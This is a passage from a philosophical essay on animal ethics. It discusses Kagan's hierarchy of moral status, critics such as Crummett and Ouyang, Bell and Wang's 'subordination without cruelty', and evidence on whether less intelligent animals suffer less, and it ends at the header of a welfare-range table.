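McMahan illustrates the problem with a dying animal that we can save, but that will then have only a few days of moderate happiness, five neutral years and a few weeks of intense suffering. His account could imply that we should save it, because the happiness is near and the suffering is far away. He finds this counterintuitive, so he adds a principle that many people accept about creating new lives. On this principle, the prospect of a bad life is a reason not to create it, but the prospect of a good life is not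 by itself a reason to create it. He argues that the dying animal's future suffering likewise counts fully against saving it, no matter how weakly the animal is now connected to that suffering.

The reverse case is still a problem for McMahan's account. Suppose that saving an animal would cause it a few days of moderate suffering, followed by five neutral years and ten very happy ones. If the animal has some connection to its future, the account may still imply that it is better to let it die. McMahan concedes that this seems implausible, though not highly implausible. Most people with a young dog in that condition would probably save it and say they were doing it for the dog.

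Harman's argument weakens the claim that killing a pig needs no justification more than it weakens the claim that killing a pig is less bad than killing a person. In the table above, even the weakly connected being's death is five times as bad as its hour of pain, so if causing the pain needs a justification, causing the death does too. Harman accepts that someone could avoid her conclusion by holding that the reasons against causing animals pain are also weak, but a defender of equal consideration can't do that.

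### Are these interests chosen because they are human?

Francione and the animal rights writer Joan Dunayer object to favouring some animals for their resemblance to humans. In *Advancing Animal Rights*, Dunayer (2007) uses the term "new speciesists" for people who support basic rights only for the animals that seem most like humans. She quotes Francione's warning that research on animal minds could create "new hierarchies", in which great apes join a preferred group and other animals remain property.

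Davis (2001), in *Rebuilding the Wall*, similarly accuses Singer and Regan of "intelligenceism". He compares thinking and planning to an eagle's eyesight and a camel's ability to go without water, much as Francione does with birds and flying. He considers it just as arbitrary to favour animals for planning as for seeing well.

An animal's capacities affect what it can lose. Blinding an eagle is probably worse for it than blinding a mole is for the mole, because the eagle relies on its eyes for almost everything it does. Similarly, the ability to plan affects how much death harms an animal, and it would matter just as much in an animal that was nothing like us. Regan's willingness to drown a million humans for one dog also shows that his principle doesn't favour our species. It would give much cleverer aliens priority over us for a place in the lifeboat if they had more to lose, though it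 still wouldn't allow them to farm us.

The objection is stronger against the way people estimate these losses. Regan says human life can have a special richness because of our cognitive, aesthetic, moral and spiritual capacities, but humans drew up that list. A dog may get many different satisfactions from smells we can't detect, and we might count them all as one opportunity for satisfaction while counting each kind of music separately. McMahan's account has the same difficulty with measuring the good in an animal's future. His other factor is less affected, because researchers can test memory and foresight in species very unlike ours.

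They may find more of both than philosophers expect. In his comment on Singer's chapter, the philosopher Stephen Clark complains that philosophers often repeat ancient stereotypes about animals without finding out what they are like. He thinks very few complex animals lack memory or any foresight. If he is right, many animals belong closer to the left-hand column of the table, and killing them is worse than Singer and McMahan suppose.

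## Views that rank animals by moral status

Clark's point about memory and foresight is relevant to how much an animal loses when it dies. People who believe in a hierarchy of moral status think that an equal loss also matters more in some animals than in others.

The fullest defence of the view that some animals have higher moral status than others is Kagan's *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). Kagan starts from the premises that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees and that, unless something special prevents it, a being with more of these features counts for more. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, identifies the features as the capacity for pleasure and pain, and agency, which at its simplest means having preferences about how one's life goes. People have far more developed agency than dogs, and dogs have more than flies, so on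 Kagan's view people count for more than dogs and dogs for more than flies.

Because of the word "unless", Kagan's second premise says only what to expect if nobody can explain why things should be otherwise. That matters because a property can come in degrees without making anyone count for more. Voters differ in age, for example, but older voters don't get more votes. A unitarian can offer an explanation, at least for pain. How strongly a pain calls for relief depends on how bad it is for whoever feels it, and if a sophisticated mind makes the pain worse, that is already included in how bad it is.

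Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, dispute the list of features used to rank animals. Kagan thinks that HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would have moral standing even if it felt nothing, because it has goals and acts on them. They reply that if having goals is only a matter of behaviour, a thermostat has a goal too, since it registers a room's temperature and acts to change it. If having goals requires feeling desire, then an unfeeling HAL has none, and agency never occurs without sentience. Kagan told them that a thermostat's behaviour is too simple to count, but they doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between behaviour that is too simple and behaviour that is complex enough. However, it is also hard to say how complex a nervous system has to be before an animal feels pain, and few people conclude from this that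 sentience doesn't matter.

How intelligence affects an animal's moral status depends on what gives a being standing. If agency does, then more sophisticated agency, which requires intelligence, is a natural reason for higher status. If only sentience does, the same reasoning would rank animals by how much they can feel, and a more intelligent animal would rank no higher unless it could also feel more.

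### Mice, people and fair shares

Kagan's main argument against unitarianism is about distribution. Many people care how well-being is distributed as well as how much of it there is. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, repeats Kagan's example of a world where men are extremely well off and women extremely badly off. It seems better to help the women, even if the same effort would benefit the men slightly more.

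If animals have the same moral status as people, any priority we give to the worse off has to cover animals too. Schukraft gives an example in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*. Suppose a mouse's welfare can never exceed 10 on some scale, while a person's can reach 100. A mouse at 9 has nearly the best life a mouse can have, while a person at 10 is doing very badly by human standards. But the mouse is slightly worse off, so if the two count equally and the worse off come first, we ought to help the mouse. Even at its maximum of 10, the mouse would only be as well off as the person.

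Kagan finds this kind of conclusion absurd. He doesn't think we should leave expensive cheeses out for mice, and he would rather give up unitarianism than stop caring about distribution. Crummett explains that one of Kagan's suggestions is that everyone should have enough, but that "enough" is less for a being of lower status. With invented numbers, a single standard of 50 would leave the person 40 short and the mouse 41 short. If the standard for mice is 5, the mouse, which has 9, already has more than enough.

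Brouwer and van der Deijl answer that a unitarian doesn't have to favor the mouse over the person. Suppose $10 will buy either a malaria net for the person or a fancy cheese for the mouse. If the net adds 5 units of welfare and the cheese adds half a unit, we should choose the cheese only if a unit for the mouse counts more than ten times as much as a unit for the person. It would be strange to give the mouse that much priority when their welfare levels are 9 and 10. Brouwer and van der Deijl also doubt that we know how to make mice much better off, since cheese might disturb their habitat and we can't do much to lengthen their lives.

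This deals with the practical worry, but Crummett thinks Kagan has another. Kagan finds it hard to believe that the gap between mice and people is objectionable at all, even where we could help either by the same amount. Crummett replies with cases of beings with similar minds but different lifespans. Elves in fantasy novels live for centuries, but readers don't think a society of humans and elves should heavily favour humans for that reason. Greenland sharks live for roughly 300 to 500 years and mice for one or two. Suppose their psychological capacities are about equal, so that Kagan would give them the same status. If a zookeeper could improve either enclosure and the sharks would benefit much more, few people would insist on helping the mice to make up for their short lives.

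Crummett's explanation is that we tend not to mind inequality when nature causes it. If we are right not to mind, a unitarian can say that the inequality between mice and people is unobjectionable too. If we are wrong, our intuitions about such gaps are unreliable, and Kagan's argument relies on one of them. Kagan could answer that the mice and the sharks both live long enough. But we seem to judge what is long enough by how long a species normally lives, which isn't supposed to affect status on his view.

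Other critics say the intuition is biased. Ouyang points out that an emperor in ancient China would have found it absurd to give most of his wealth to ordinary people, and thinks humans are in a similar position towards animals. The bias may be worse in our case, because animals can't petition, strike or revolt. Elmore (2022), in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, recounts a related complaint from Jeff Sebo, who thinks people underestimate animals' abilities, favour their own species and don't want to make the changes that taking animals seriously would require. Sebo therefore objects to relying so heavily on intuitions about simple cases. The philosopher Nicolas Delon says Kagan sometimes seems to reason that we obviously aren't going to help rats, so rats must count for much less than people.

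Elmore replies that Kagan took care to avoid such biases, and that people who work in animal ethics may have a bias of their own against hierarchy. Neither side can settle much by diagnosing the other. It would help to take people out of the example. Suppose the choice is between the thriving mouse at 9 and a sick elephant at 10 that could have been at 50. Many people would probably still help the elephant first, and human self-interest wouldn't explain why. But a difference in status isn't the only explanation left. The elephant has fallen much further below the life it could have had, and perhaps that is what matters. (Kagan could reply that this is hierarchy under another name, since how much a unit of welfare counts would then depend on whose it is.)

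Brouwer and van der Deijl also find it odd that Kagan objects to a moral view for demanding too much, since his first book, *The Limits of Morality*, argued that morality demands far more of us than we like to admit. If Crummett reads him correctly, though, Kagan's main complaint is that a contented mouse has no claim to the sacrifice, not that the sacrifice is too large.

### Counting the same capacities twice

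Kagan also has a more direct argument. If a person and an animal have the same amount of well-being at stake, he is inclined to think it better to help the person. He admits that he can't construct a case in which we could be certain that the amounts are the same. Lloyd meant the stubbed-toe example to be such a case. Lloyd reports in a footnote that Kagan at first agreed that the dog's pain mattered as much as the human's. Later Kagan was inclined to think that the human's counted for more, though he felt this less strongly than in the toothache case. Lloyd suspects that any such feeling comes from a failure of empathy, because it is easier to imagine being another human than being a dog.

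The intuition fades as the pain gets simpler, which is some evidence that it was partly about other things the person stood to lose. This also leads to the objection that Kagan counts the same capacities twice. Suppose a person loses 100 units of welfare by dying and a dog loses 20. A unitarian will say that the person's death is five times as bad. If the dog also has a status weight of 0.5, its death counts for 10, and the person's death is ten times as bad. The person had more to lose because they could make plans and form deep friendships, and Kagan then appeals to much the same abilities to justify the status weight that doubles the ratio.

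Brouwer and van der Deijl call this unfair and unnecessary, since anyone who wants human losses to weigh more against a concern for distribution could give more weight to the difference in welfare. They also describe a villain who forces us to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, both of whom will forget it immediately. The human can appreciate fine art, but that ability seems to have nothing to do with the pain.

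The same fact can make an act worse in two ways without being counted twice. A child's small size, for example, can make a blow both more painful and more cowardly. But each effect needs its own explanation, which we can give in the child's case. Ouyang reports that Kagan values agency because an agent has a will that merits respect. This would explain why it is worse to override a person's decisions than a dog's, but not why a headache that nobody chose and that interferes with no decision should be worse in a person than in a dog.

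Delon accepts that basing status on features that don't affect welfare would also avoid double counting, but can't see why features unrelated to what can harm or benefit a being should affect how we treat it. Delon prefers a hierarchy in which some animals give us stronger reasons to protect them because their interests are more numerous, more complex or stronger. Singer could accept that, and Delon thinks that for practical purposes Singer already has a hierarchy.

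Kagan makes almost the same observation for the opposite purpose. According to Elmore, Kagan notes that unitarians would save a drowning person before a drowning mouse because the person has more to lose. He thinks this commits them to a standing presumption in favour of beings with richer minds, which already looks like hierarchy. Both kinds of ranking favour saving the person over the mouse, but in the villain case only Kagan's gives us a reason to assign more of the pain to the animal.

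### Half a dozen levels

If moral status depends on mental capacities, some people also seem to count for slightly more than others, since adults differ in memory, foresight and self-control. Kagan replies that these differences are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly, and that we can ignore them in practice. He is fairly content with this answer, but knows that many people won't accept even a tiny real difference in status between two ordinary adults.

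One could instead hold that status rises with capacity through the animal kingdom and then stays flat across the human range, much like Huemer's graph of Caplan's view. Kagan rejects this because he sees no reason to treat the human range as special. He prefers a view on which status is flat within each of several ranges of capacity and jumps between them, so minor differences between fish, like those between humans, don't affect their status.

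He gets the staircase from what he calls practical realism, the idea that we should judge moral rules by how well they would work for agents with our actual knowledge and motivation. A rule consequentialist, who favours whichever rules have the best results, may support a simple ban on harming innocent people because we are bad at spotting the exceptions. Similarly, Kagan thinks that a scheme with twenty levels of status would lead to too many mistakes about who belongs where. He expects about six at most, with one for people and perhaps five for animals:

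- great apes, dolphins, whales and squid
- dogs, pigs and parrots
- rabbits, cows and squirrels
- other birds, fish and reptiles
- insects and spiders

Kagan offers this list only as an illustration, and says he knows too little about animals to draw the real divisions. It shows how rough those divisions might be, since it puts the chicken and the fish from the hot iron case on the same level, two below the pig. Magpies are on that level too, though they pass the mirror test, which pigs have not passed. Schukraft quotes the philosopher Jean Kazez on a deeper problem with any such list. Bower birds are artistic, crows are clever and wolves are sociable, but we can't rank the three species because we have no settled view of how much each of these traits is worth.

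We would normally assign animals to levels by species or some broader group. Kagan thinks this would protect them better than case-by-case judgements, because most of us would place animals far too low if we had to estimate their abilities ourselves. But he allows exceptions. If a vitamin turned a golden retriever into a dog that wrote poetry and discussed its plans for next summer, it should have the same status as we do. (Humans whose capacities are far below the usual range raise a harder version of the same issue. Kagan gives some weight to the fact that they could have been persons.)

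Kagan accepts that beings with much greater capacities than humans might have a higher moral status, and finds the thought humbling but not unacceptable. This makes him more consistent than Caplan, who holds that moral status stops rising just above the human level.

Ouyang objects that practical realism makes an individual's status depend on who is doing the ranking. In Ouyang's example, humans can't reliably detect the small difference between the minds of two ordinary men, Luka and Peter, so the human scheme gives both a status of 1. Aliens who can keep track of 100,000 levels give Luka 1 and Peter 1.1. A doctor can save only one of them, and the rest of Luka's life would contain slightly more welfare, 1.05 units to Peter's 1. If welfare is multiplied by status, the doctor should save Luka on the human scheme (1.05 to 1) but Peter on the alien scheme (1.1 to 1.05). According to practical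 realism, both schemes are literally true. Better tests of human abilities could also let our descendants detect such small differences, and then they would have to rank each other.

A rule consequentialist might accept that different communities should have different rules, just as drivers with slower reactions should have lower speed limits. The correct speed limit depends on who uses the road, but moral status is supposed to be how much a person counts in their own right. It would be strange if that changed when someone more intelligent arrived. Kagan could return to his first answer, that the differences in status are real but too small to act on. This avoids the contradiction, but it gives up the claim that all ordinary adults have exactly the same status.

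### What a lower weight permits

Whether a hierarchy of moral status permits cruelty depends on how far apart its levels are. Suppose an animal's status gives it a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and an act harms the animal by *h* and benefits people by *b*. If nothing else counts, the act is unjustified whenever *w* × *h* is greater than *b*. If burning an animal does 100 units of harm and gives someone 1 unit of amusement, it is permissible only if *w* is at most 0.01.

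Kagan doesn't say how much each level counts. Schukraft notes that each level might be worth only slightly more than the one below it, or twice as much, or ten times as much. The table applies the twofold and tenfold differences to Kagan's illustrative levels and shows how large a benefit must be to outweigh 100 units of harm.

| Level | Weight if each level counts half as much as the one above | Benefit must exceed | Weight if each level counts a tenth as much | Benefit must exceed |
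| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Great apes, dolphins | 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Dogs, pigs | 0.25 | 25 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Rabbits, cows | 0.125 | 12.5 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Other birds, fish | 0.0625 | 6.25 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Insects, spiders | 0.031 | 3.1 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

On the first scale, which is shallow, an amusement worth 1 doesn't justify burning any of the animals, even a beetle (assuming it can suffer that much). On the second, which is steep, it justifies burning a rabbit or a chicken. So the license objection succeeds only against steep hierarchies, although shallow ones also give less weight to less intelligent animals.

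Even a shallow hierarchy permits things that equal consideration would not. If an animal's interests have a weight of 0.1, 100 units of harm to it count as 10, so a benefit of 11 units is enough to justify the harm. The same harm to a person would need a benefit of more than 100. Believers in hierarchy may want this result for medical experiments, but the benefit doesn't have to be medical or go to one person. If eleven spectators each get 1 unit of pleasure from watching a bear fight dogs, their pleasure would justify 100 units of harm to the bear. The same reasoning would let beings of higher moral status than ours harm us for benefits smaller than the harm.

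Equal consideration doesn't completely avoid the problem, because a crowd of 101 would still outweigh the animal when *w* is 1. Hierarchy only reduces the size of the crowd needed.

The obvious response is that a torturer's pleasure shouldn't count at all. Crummett quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in support, who wrote, "Malicious claims have no standing before the bar of justice." She was writing about envy, particularly in the film *Amadeus*, where the composer Salieri treats Mozart's greater talent as an injury to himself. Pleasure in someone's pain seems an even clearer case of malice. A hedonistic utilitarian such as Bentham can't easily exclude the torturer's pleasure, because on that theory any pleasure is good in itself, but Kagan's hierarchy doesn't depend on hedonism.

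Refusing to count malicious pleasure as a benefit would protect the bear from its audience, but not the cat in Huemer's dialogue, which the boys burn because they need a torch. They take no pleasure in burning it, and the convenience they gain is an innocent benefit. To condemn indifferent cruelty as well, a hierarchy must either give the animal's interests enough weight that small conveniences can't outweigh them or rely on something besides that weight.

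Rights could protect animals with lower moral status. Suppose, following the rule about multiples that Lloyd describes, that we may cause a person pain only for a benefit at least 1,000 times as large. An animal with a tenth of a person's status might then have a multiple of 100. Causing it 100 units of harm would require a benefit of 10,000 units, far more than eleven spectators would gain. According to Elmore, Kagan rejects the view that only people have such rights, because animals are unlikely to lack entirely whatever capacity the rights rest on. But Kagan can't set the animals' multiples too high, because he wants to allow Tom, a man stranded on an island, to kill fish or deer to stay alive. He thinks that unitarians who believe in strong rights have to forbid this.

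Kagan insists that ranking animals below people doesn't excuse how people treat them now, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". He thinks animals count for less than people but for far more than we usually acknowledge, and he worries that readers will take his book as a defence of current practice. He admits that the book doesn't contain the argument against that practice, because the argument would need a worked-out hierarchical theory, which nobody has yet.

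The table shows why he needs the argument. On the steeper scale, a hen's misery would count for so little that slightly cheaper eggs could outweigh it. His two premises don't rule out that scale, so his verdict on farming depends on a separate judgement that animals' weights aren't so small. That judgement is plausible, since few people who watched a hen burn would think its pain ten thousand times less important than a person's, but it is an intuition about animals, like the ones his critics distrust.

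Elmore still sees a practical advantage in the view. Most people already believe that animals matter less than humans, so a theory consistent with this belief may be more likely to persuade them to change how they treat animals. Kagan similarly fears that efforts to secure decent treatment for animals will fail until philosophers take hierarchy seriously.

### Subordination without cruelty

A view that ranks animals can also forbid cruelty at every rank, rather than rely on giving lower-ranked animals enough weight. Daniel A. Bell and Wang Pei take this approach in *Just Hierarchy* (2020), which defends several kinds of social hierarchy. According to *Is Daniel a Monster?* (Ebert, Giroux et al., 2022), Bell and Wang think people may use animals for human purposes but may not be cruel to them, a position they call "subordination without cruelty". They base the ban partly on animals' capacity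 to suffer and partly on the claim that people who are cruel to animals are more likely to be cruel to humans.

Bell and Wang think that we owe more to animals that are intelligent, that depend on our care or that are cute. Ditmanson (2023), in *Animals and Just Hierarchies*, describes them as ranking animals by their relationships with humans. Bell and Wang say that scientists testing a treatment for a human illness should obviously use a rat rather than an ape. But on their view a low rank doesn't permit cruelty, so torturing a rat for fun is still wrong. Their view, as they state it, therefore avoids the objection that ranking animals gives people license to mistreat the lower ones.

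Ebert and colleagues argue that Bell and Wang's ban on cruelty does very little to protect animals. Bell and Wang don't define cruelty, and their examples suggest that they understand it narrowly. Bell hit the family cat, Didi, for biting him. In its last weeks, Didi lay on the stairs in terrible pain. Another cat, Xiao Bao, jumped to its death from an open twenty-second-floor window after someone sprayed it with water for scratching the furniture. Bell and Wang regret some of this but don't consider it cruel. They also don't consider it cruel to use animals in medical experiments or kill them for food.

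Ebert and colleagues conclude that Bell and Wang judge cruelty by whether the suffering serves a human purpose they find reasonable, not by how much the animal suffers. If the ban on cruelty covers all severe and avoidable suffering, it forbids many of the uses that the animals' rank is supposed to permit. If it covers only suffering without a good enough purpose, and an animal's low rank makes most human purposes good enough, then it forbids hardly anything except sadism, and even the boys with the torch could claim that they had a purpose.

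The case for the ranking is also weak. Bell and Wang argue that if animals had the same rights as humans, we would be as outraged when people violated animals' rights as when they violated humans', and we aren't. Ebert and colleagues reply that these feelings come from the customs in dispute, and that a rat has as much interest as a gorilla in not being poisoned or operated on. They also point out that others who accept a hierarchy draw very different conclusions from it. McMahan and Kagan rank people above animals but think eating meat is usually very hard to justify, while Bell and Wang would let people go on serving turkey at Thanksgiving.

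Some philosophers object to the subordination of animals in itself. Magaña (2025) argues that certain social hierarchies between humans and animals may be unjust as relationships, even if the animals have no sense of self-worth that could be hurt.

Ranking animals is compatible with banning cruelty if the ban applies whatever the cruelty is for. A prison can give guards authority over prisoners and still forbid them to beat anyone for any reason. Bell and Wang could likewise list things that nobody may do to any sentient animal, whatever the benefit. The list would protect a chicken as firmly as an ape. But if it included keeping animals in pain or in cages too small to turn around in, it would also rule out much of modern farming, and the ranking would then apply to far fewer uses of animals.

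## Whether less intelligent animals suffer less

Kagan and Singer disagree about how much a chicken's pain counts when it is as bad as a chimpanzee's, but they agree that a worse pain counts for more. So if the hot iron hurts the chimpanzee more than it hurts the chicken, which is a question of fact, both can say that burning the chimpanzee does more harm.

Some differences in pain between species have nothing to do with intelligence. In a 2020 review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Schukraft mentions that fish from temperate waters have pain receptors more sensitive to heat damage than those of tropical fish. The same heat might therefore hurt a trout more than a guppy, regardless of how intelligent either is.

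An animal's intelligence could affect how much a burn hurts or how much other suffering comes with it, such as dread beforehand and fear afterwards.

### How intelligence could make suffering worse

According to Akhtar (2012), in *Animal Pain and Welfare*, many philosophers and biologists believe that animals feel physical pain but have too little awareness of themselves and of time to experience the further suffering it brings to people. She rejects this view. Rakover (2019), in *Animals Suffer Too*, gives the example of someone dying of cancer, who feels both the pain of the tumour and the agony of knowing that it is incurable. A dog with the same tumour would presumably feel only the pain.

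Anxious anticipation can also increase people's sensitivity to pain, according to research cited by Schukraft, who points out that someone who knows a migraine could strike at any moment lives with a dread that a simpler mind would not feel. People also judge pains to be more severe when they think them unjust, though nobody has yet shown that the sense of injustice causes the difference.

Emotional suffering can be worse than physical pain. In a 2011 study by Graham, Higuera and Lora, people with severe depression lost about 80% of their wellbeing, nearly twice as much as people with extreme pain or discomfort. If only intelligent animals could become depressed, they could lose much more wellbeing than other animals. But some symptoms of depression also appear in other animals. Dogs that receive repeated, unavoidable electric shocks eventually stop trying to escape, even when they can. Fruit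 flies shaken for several days lose much of their interest in a sweet reward. Nobody knows whether the flies feel anything, but the dogs' behavior is evidence against the idea that despair requires a human-like mind. Grief may also depend more on how an animal lives than on how well it reasons, since nearly all mammal mothers bond with their young.

Huemer (2016), in *The Huemer Graph*, suggests a more direct link between intelligence and pain:

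1. Consciousness comes in degrees.
2. A pain is worse the more conscious it is. It gets less bad when we manage to turn our attention away from it, and a completely unconscious pain wouldn't be bad at all.
3. The animals we think of as less intelligent are, in general, less conscious.

It follows that a cow's pain is probably less bad than a similar pain in a person, though Huemer doubts that the difference comes anywhere near Caplan's factor of a million. (He accepts that a baby's pain would also be less bad in itself than an adult's, but adds that babies are easier to hurt.)

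The third step is the weak one. Huemer calls it reasonable rather than obviously correct, and his own example of attention may count against it. If shifting our attention away from a pain makes it less bad, an animal that can't shift its attention doesn't get that relief. A cow may usually be less aware than we are and still be aware of nothing but pain while someone is branding her.

It is also unclear what it means for one animal to be more conscious than another. If an animal is conscious whenever there is something it is like to be that animal, then consciousness is all or nothing. Animals' experiences can still differ in vividness and variety, but the two don't have to go together. A person who loses their sight has fewer kinds of experience, but their toothaches hurt as much as ever. Benjamin Kennedy, a reader of Huemer's post, complained that Huemer had only relabelled the horizontal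 axis of Caplan's graph and still had to decide where to draw the points. That is a little unfair, because Huemer can explain why consciousness would matter to pain, whereas Caplan doesn't explain why intelligence would. Still, nobody knows where animals such as cows belong on the new axis.

### How it could make suffering milder

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, in a 2011 essay for Boing Boing, argues that less intelligent animals might feel more pain. He thinks pain evolved as a warning not to repeat actions that damage the body. A clever animal can work out for itself what is dangerous, so mild pain may be enough to teach it, while a slower one might need a "massive wallop of pain". Dawkins offers this only as a possibility, but he firmly concludes that we have no general reason to think animals feel pain less acutely than we do, and that we should treat branding cattle or castrating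 them without anaesthetic as morally equivalent to doing the same to people.

One reader of the essay replied that the idea wasn't plausible at all. The reader argued that a smarter species has more ways to go wrong and more urges that have nothing to do with eating or mating. Even people can't calculate how each action will affect their chances of reproducing, and they have used their intelligence to invent condoms. The reader thought the relationship between intelligence and pain was at best indeterminate.

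Another part of Dawkins's essay supports this reply. Dawkins asks why pain has to hurt so much when a painless signal in the brain could give the same warning. He answers that an animal with conflicting urges might ignore such a signal. If so, the animals with the most conflicting urges should need the strongest pain, and those animals may well be the intelligent ones.

Dawkins's argument also works only for animals that live long enough to use what pain teaches them. Schukraft reports that some researchers expect short-lived animals to be less sensitive to pain for this reason. Learning may also depend less on how strong a pain is than on how reliably it follows the action. So evolutionary reasoning can predict either more or less pain in simple animals, and we can't tell which effect is larger without measurements.

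Akhtar instead points out that people can make their pain less intense by remembering times without it, expecting it to end or thinking about something else. Her main argument, in the passages that Rakover quotes, is that people can also accept pain for the sake of something they want later. Someone getting a flu jab knows what the prick is for, but Schukraft imagines that a dog being vaccinated may feel alarmed and betrayed as well as feeling the prick. The philosopher Bernard Rollin similarly argued that there is no evidence that animals can weigh future benefits against present misery, and that pain may be worse for them because they can't come to terms with it by looking forward to life without it.

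Accepting pain for a good reason doesn't necessarily make it hurt less. A patient who knows that a root canal will save the tooth may feel the drill just as sharply as one who doesn't, but without the fear and confusion. Akhtar's claim that people can dull the pain itself has some support from a 2018 experiment by Bjekić and colleagues, in which people who were better at ignoring irrelevant stimuli were also less sensitive to pain. But we may not be able to infer much from a difference among people about the difference between people and pigs. Rodents may also be able to redirect their attention to some extent.

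Foresight seems to ease some pains and worsen others. James Yeates, whom Schukraft quotes, thinks that being able to form beliefs about a pain helps when the pain is predictable, controllable and temporary, and makes things worse when it is not. This seems right, so no single answer covers every kind of mistreatment. A chimpanzee that has had many injections may cope well with another, but foresight gives it no comfort when a stranger burns it with an iron, because it doesn't know why this is happening or when it will stop.

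Akhtar adds that animals with only a basic sense of time may be the worst off, because they can dread a pain but can't look forward to its end. Schukraft thinks this group could include many birds and mammals. If Akhtar is right, suffering would peak at a middle level of intelligence, quite possibly among the animals that people farm and experiment on.

### Rakover's rats

Rakover thinks animals have more foresight than Akhtar allows. Rakover cites a neighbour's dog that ran ahead to a lift, kept looking back to check that Rakover was coming, rode up and ran out towards home. Another piece of evidence is an experiment Rakover published in 1975, in which rats in one box learned to associate a light with an electric shock. Rakover then moved each rat to a second box, opened a hatch between the two, switched on the light in the first box and gave the rat gradually increasing shocks in the second.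 The rat could escape only by entering the first box, which it feared.

The rats endured shocks of up to about 23% of the original's strength before they crossed, so a rat that had received a 2-milliamp shock would cross at about 0.46 milliamps. Rakover calls this rational. A rat that crossed before feeling any pain would have learned nothing from the first box, and one that endured more than 2 milliamps would suffer more to avoid the original shock than it would have suffered from the shock itself. People often make the second mistake, as when they put off going to the dentist until the tooth hurts far more than the treatment would have.

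The experiment is good evidence that rats fear places where something has hurt them and will accept some pain to stay away. So at least one kind of suffering beyond the immediate sensation isn't unique to people. But the experiment doesn't show that a rat can take comfort in expecting a pain to end, which is what Akhtar doubts. The comparison with people is also weak, because it relies on stories about dentists, love affairs and the world wars rather than a similar experiment on people. Rakover admits that we currently have no standard for comparing the suffering that cognitive processes cause in humans and in animals.

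### What behaviour and brains can show

Researchers can observe that an animal learns to avoid a place, gives up a reward to escape a shock, or moves normally again after a painkiller. Hermit crabs given electric shocks abandon a shell they like only when the shock is bad enough to outweigh the shell's value, which Alonso and Schuck-Paim say is hard to explain by reflexes alone. In the interview *Bob Fischer on comparing the welfare of humans, chickens, pigs, octopuses, bees*, Fischer says we can measure how hard a hen will work to reach a nest box before she lays an egg. From such findings we can learn what matters to an animal and how much, compared with other things in its life.

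We can't tell from an animal's choices how bad its pain is compared with ours. Suppose a crab's shell is worth 4 to it, a weak shock has a badness of 2 and a strong shock has a badness of 6. The crab will stay in its shell through the weak shock and leave during the strong one. If we multiply all three numbers by 100, the crab will behave the same way, although its pains are a hundred times as bad. In general, if a scale *u* correctly predicts an animal's choices, so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. With people, we get around this by assuming that a stubbed toe feels roughly the same to everyone. That assumption is fairly safe for other mammals but much less safe for a crab.

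Evolution may at least rule out animals whose feelings are all extremely faint or all extremely intense. The animal advocate Matt Ball has suggested that if insects feel anything, their most intense sensation is "the palest hint of a feeling". Schukraft replies that such faint feelings would motivate an insect poorly. One possible answer, based on the crab example, is that even if all of an insect's feelings are faint, the strongest can still determine what it does. Schukraft considers this answer and thinks that anyone who gives it has to explain why motivation and intensity became separate in insects when they normally go together. In Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant*, Brian Tomasik explores the opposite idea, that a few active pain neurons could feel like the worst thing in the world to an animal with a tiny brain. Schukraft finds little evidence for this either, and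 notes that an animal whose every experience was extremely intense would be too distracted to make good decisions.

In a recent paper, Alonso and Schuck-Paim argue that whether an animal can feel and how intensely it can feel are separate evolutionary questions. Agony can be useful when an animal must stop everything else to survive, but prolonged pain interferes with feeding, breeding and the immune system. An animal could also evolve to distinguish more levels of pain without its worst pain getting any worse, much as a thermometer can have finer markings without measuring higher temperatures. So an animal that is better at telling harms apart doesn't necessarily feel worse pain, and good evidence that a crab feels pain isn't evidence that it can be in agony. A reply to *Might intense agony be widespread* calls intense pain in insects and crustaceans "an important hypothesis to investigate,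 not a default conclusion".

The evidence is better for mammals. Most of the brain regions that researchers associate with pleasure and pain in people have counterparts in other mammals. Gamma oscillations, a type of fast brain wave, are stronger in people who report more pain, and they also track signs of pain in mice and rats. The same reading may not mean the same pain in a rat and a person, but Schukraft concludes that humans and other mammals probably have roughly similar ranges of intensity. If so, people and mice differ much less in how much they can hurt than in how intelligent they are.

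An animal's behaviour can lead us to overestimate or underestimate its pain. Predators look for injured prey, so prey animals have evolved to show less pain. Some may feel less, and others may be better at hiding it. A sheep that stands quietly on a broken leg could be feeling little pain or hiding it.

### Counting neurons

Some writers have suggested weighting animals' welfare by the number of neurons they have. A person has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so a person's welfare would count about 390 times as much as a chicken's. Adam Shriver argues against relying on neuron counts in a report for Rethink Priorities.

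Neuron counts appeal partly because they are a rough guide to intelligence. They are only rough because a brain's power also depends on how many connections its neurons have, how far apart the neurons are and how fast they fire. Bees have relatively few neurons, yet they learn flexibly, recognise objects across different senses and even play. Shriver notes that some people think intelligence can lessen pain. If so, neuron counts could be a bad measure of suffering even if they measured intelligence well.

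Another argument for counting neurons is that more neurons produce more consciousness, and so more intense pain. Studies of people don't support this. One study found that people with a thicker cortex in a particular region were more sensitive to pain, but others have found more pain in people with less brain volume in pain-related areas. Despite hundreds of brain-imaging experiments, nobody can reliably tell how much pain a person is in from the number of active neurons.

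Alonso and Schuck-Paim also mention that basic feelings may depend mostly on compact, ancient structures beneath the cortex. If so, most of the extra neurons that make people clever have little to do with how much a burn hurts. Shriver would keep neuron counts as one factor among many, since pain presumably needs some minimum processing power. Tomasik is undecided but thinks small brains probably deserve more weight than their neuron counts alone would suggest, because they are more efficient.

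### Estimating welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities has also tried to estimate how intense animals' experiences can be from many traits at once. For Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* (2023), a team under the philosopher Bob Fischer assumed that welfare consists entirely of pleasure and pain, and that equal amounts count equally. The researchers reviewed the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits that might go with more intense feelings, and combined the results in several models. They then adjusted for the speed at which each species may experience time and for the chance that it is sentient at all. These are some of the results, with the human range set at 1:

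| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
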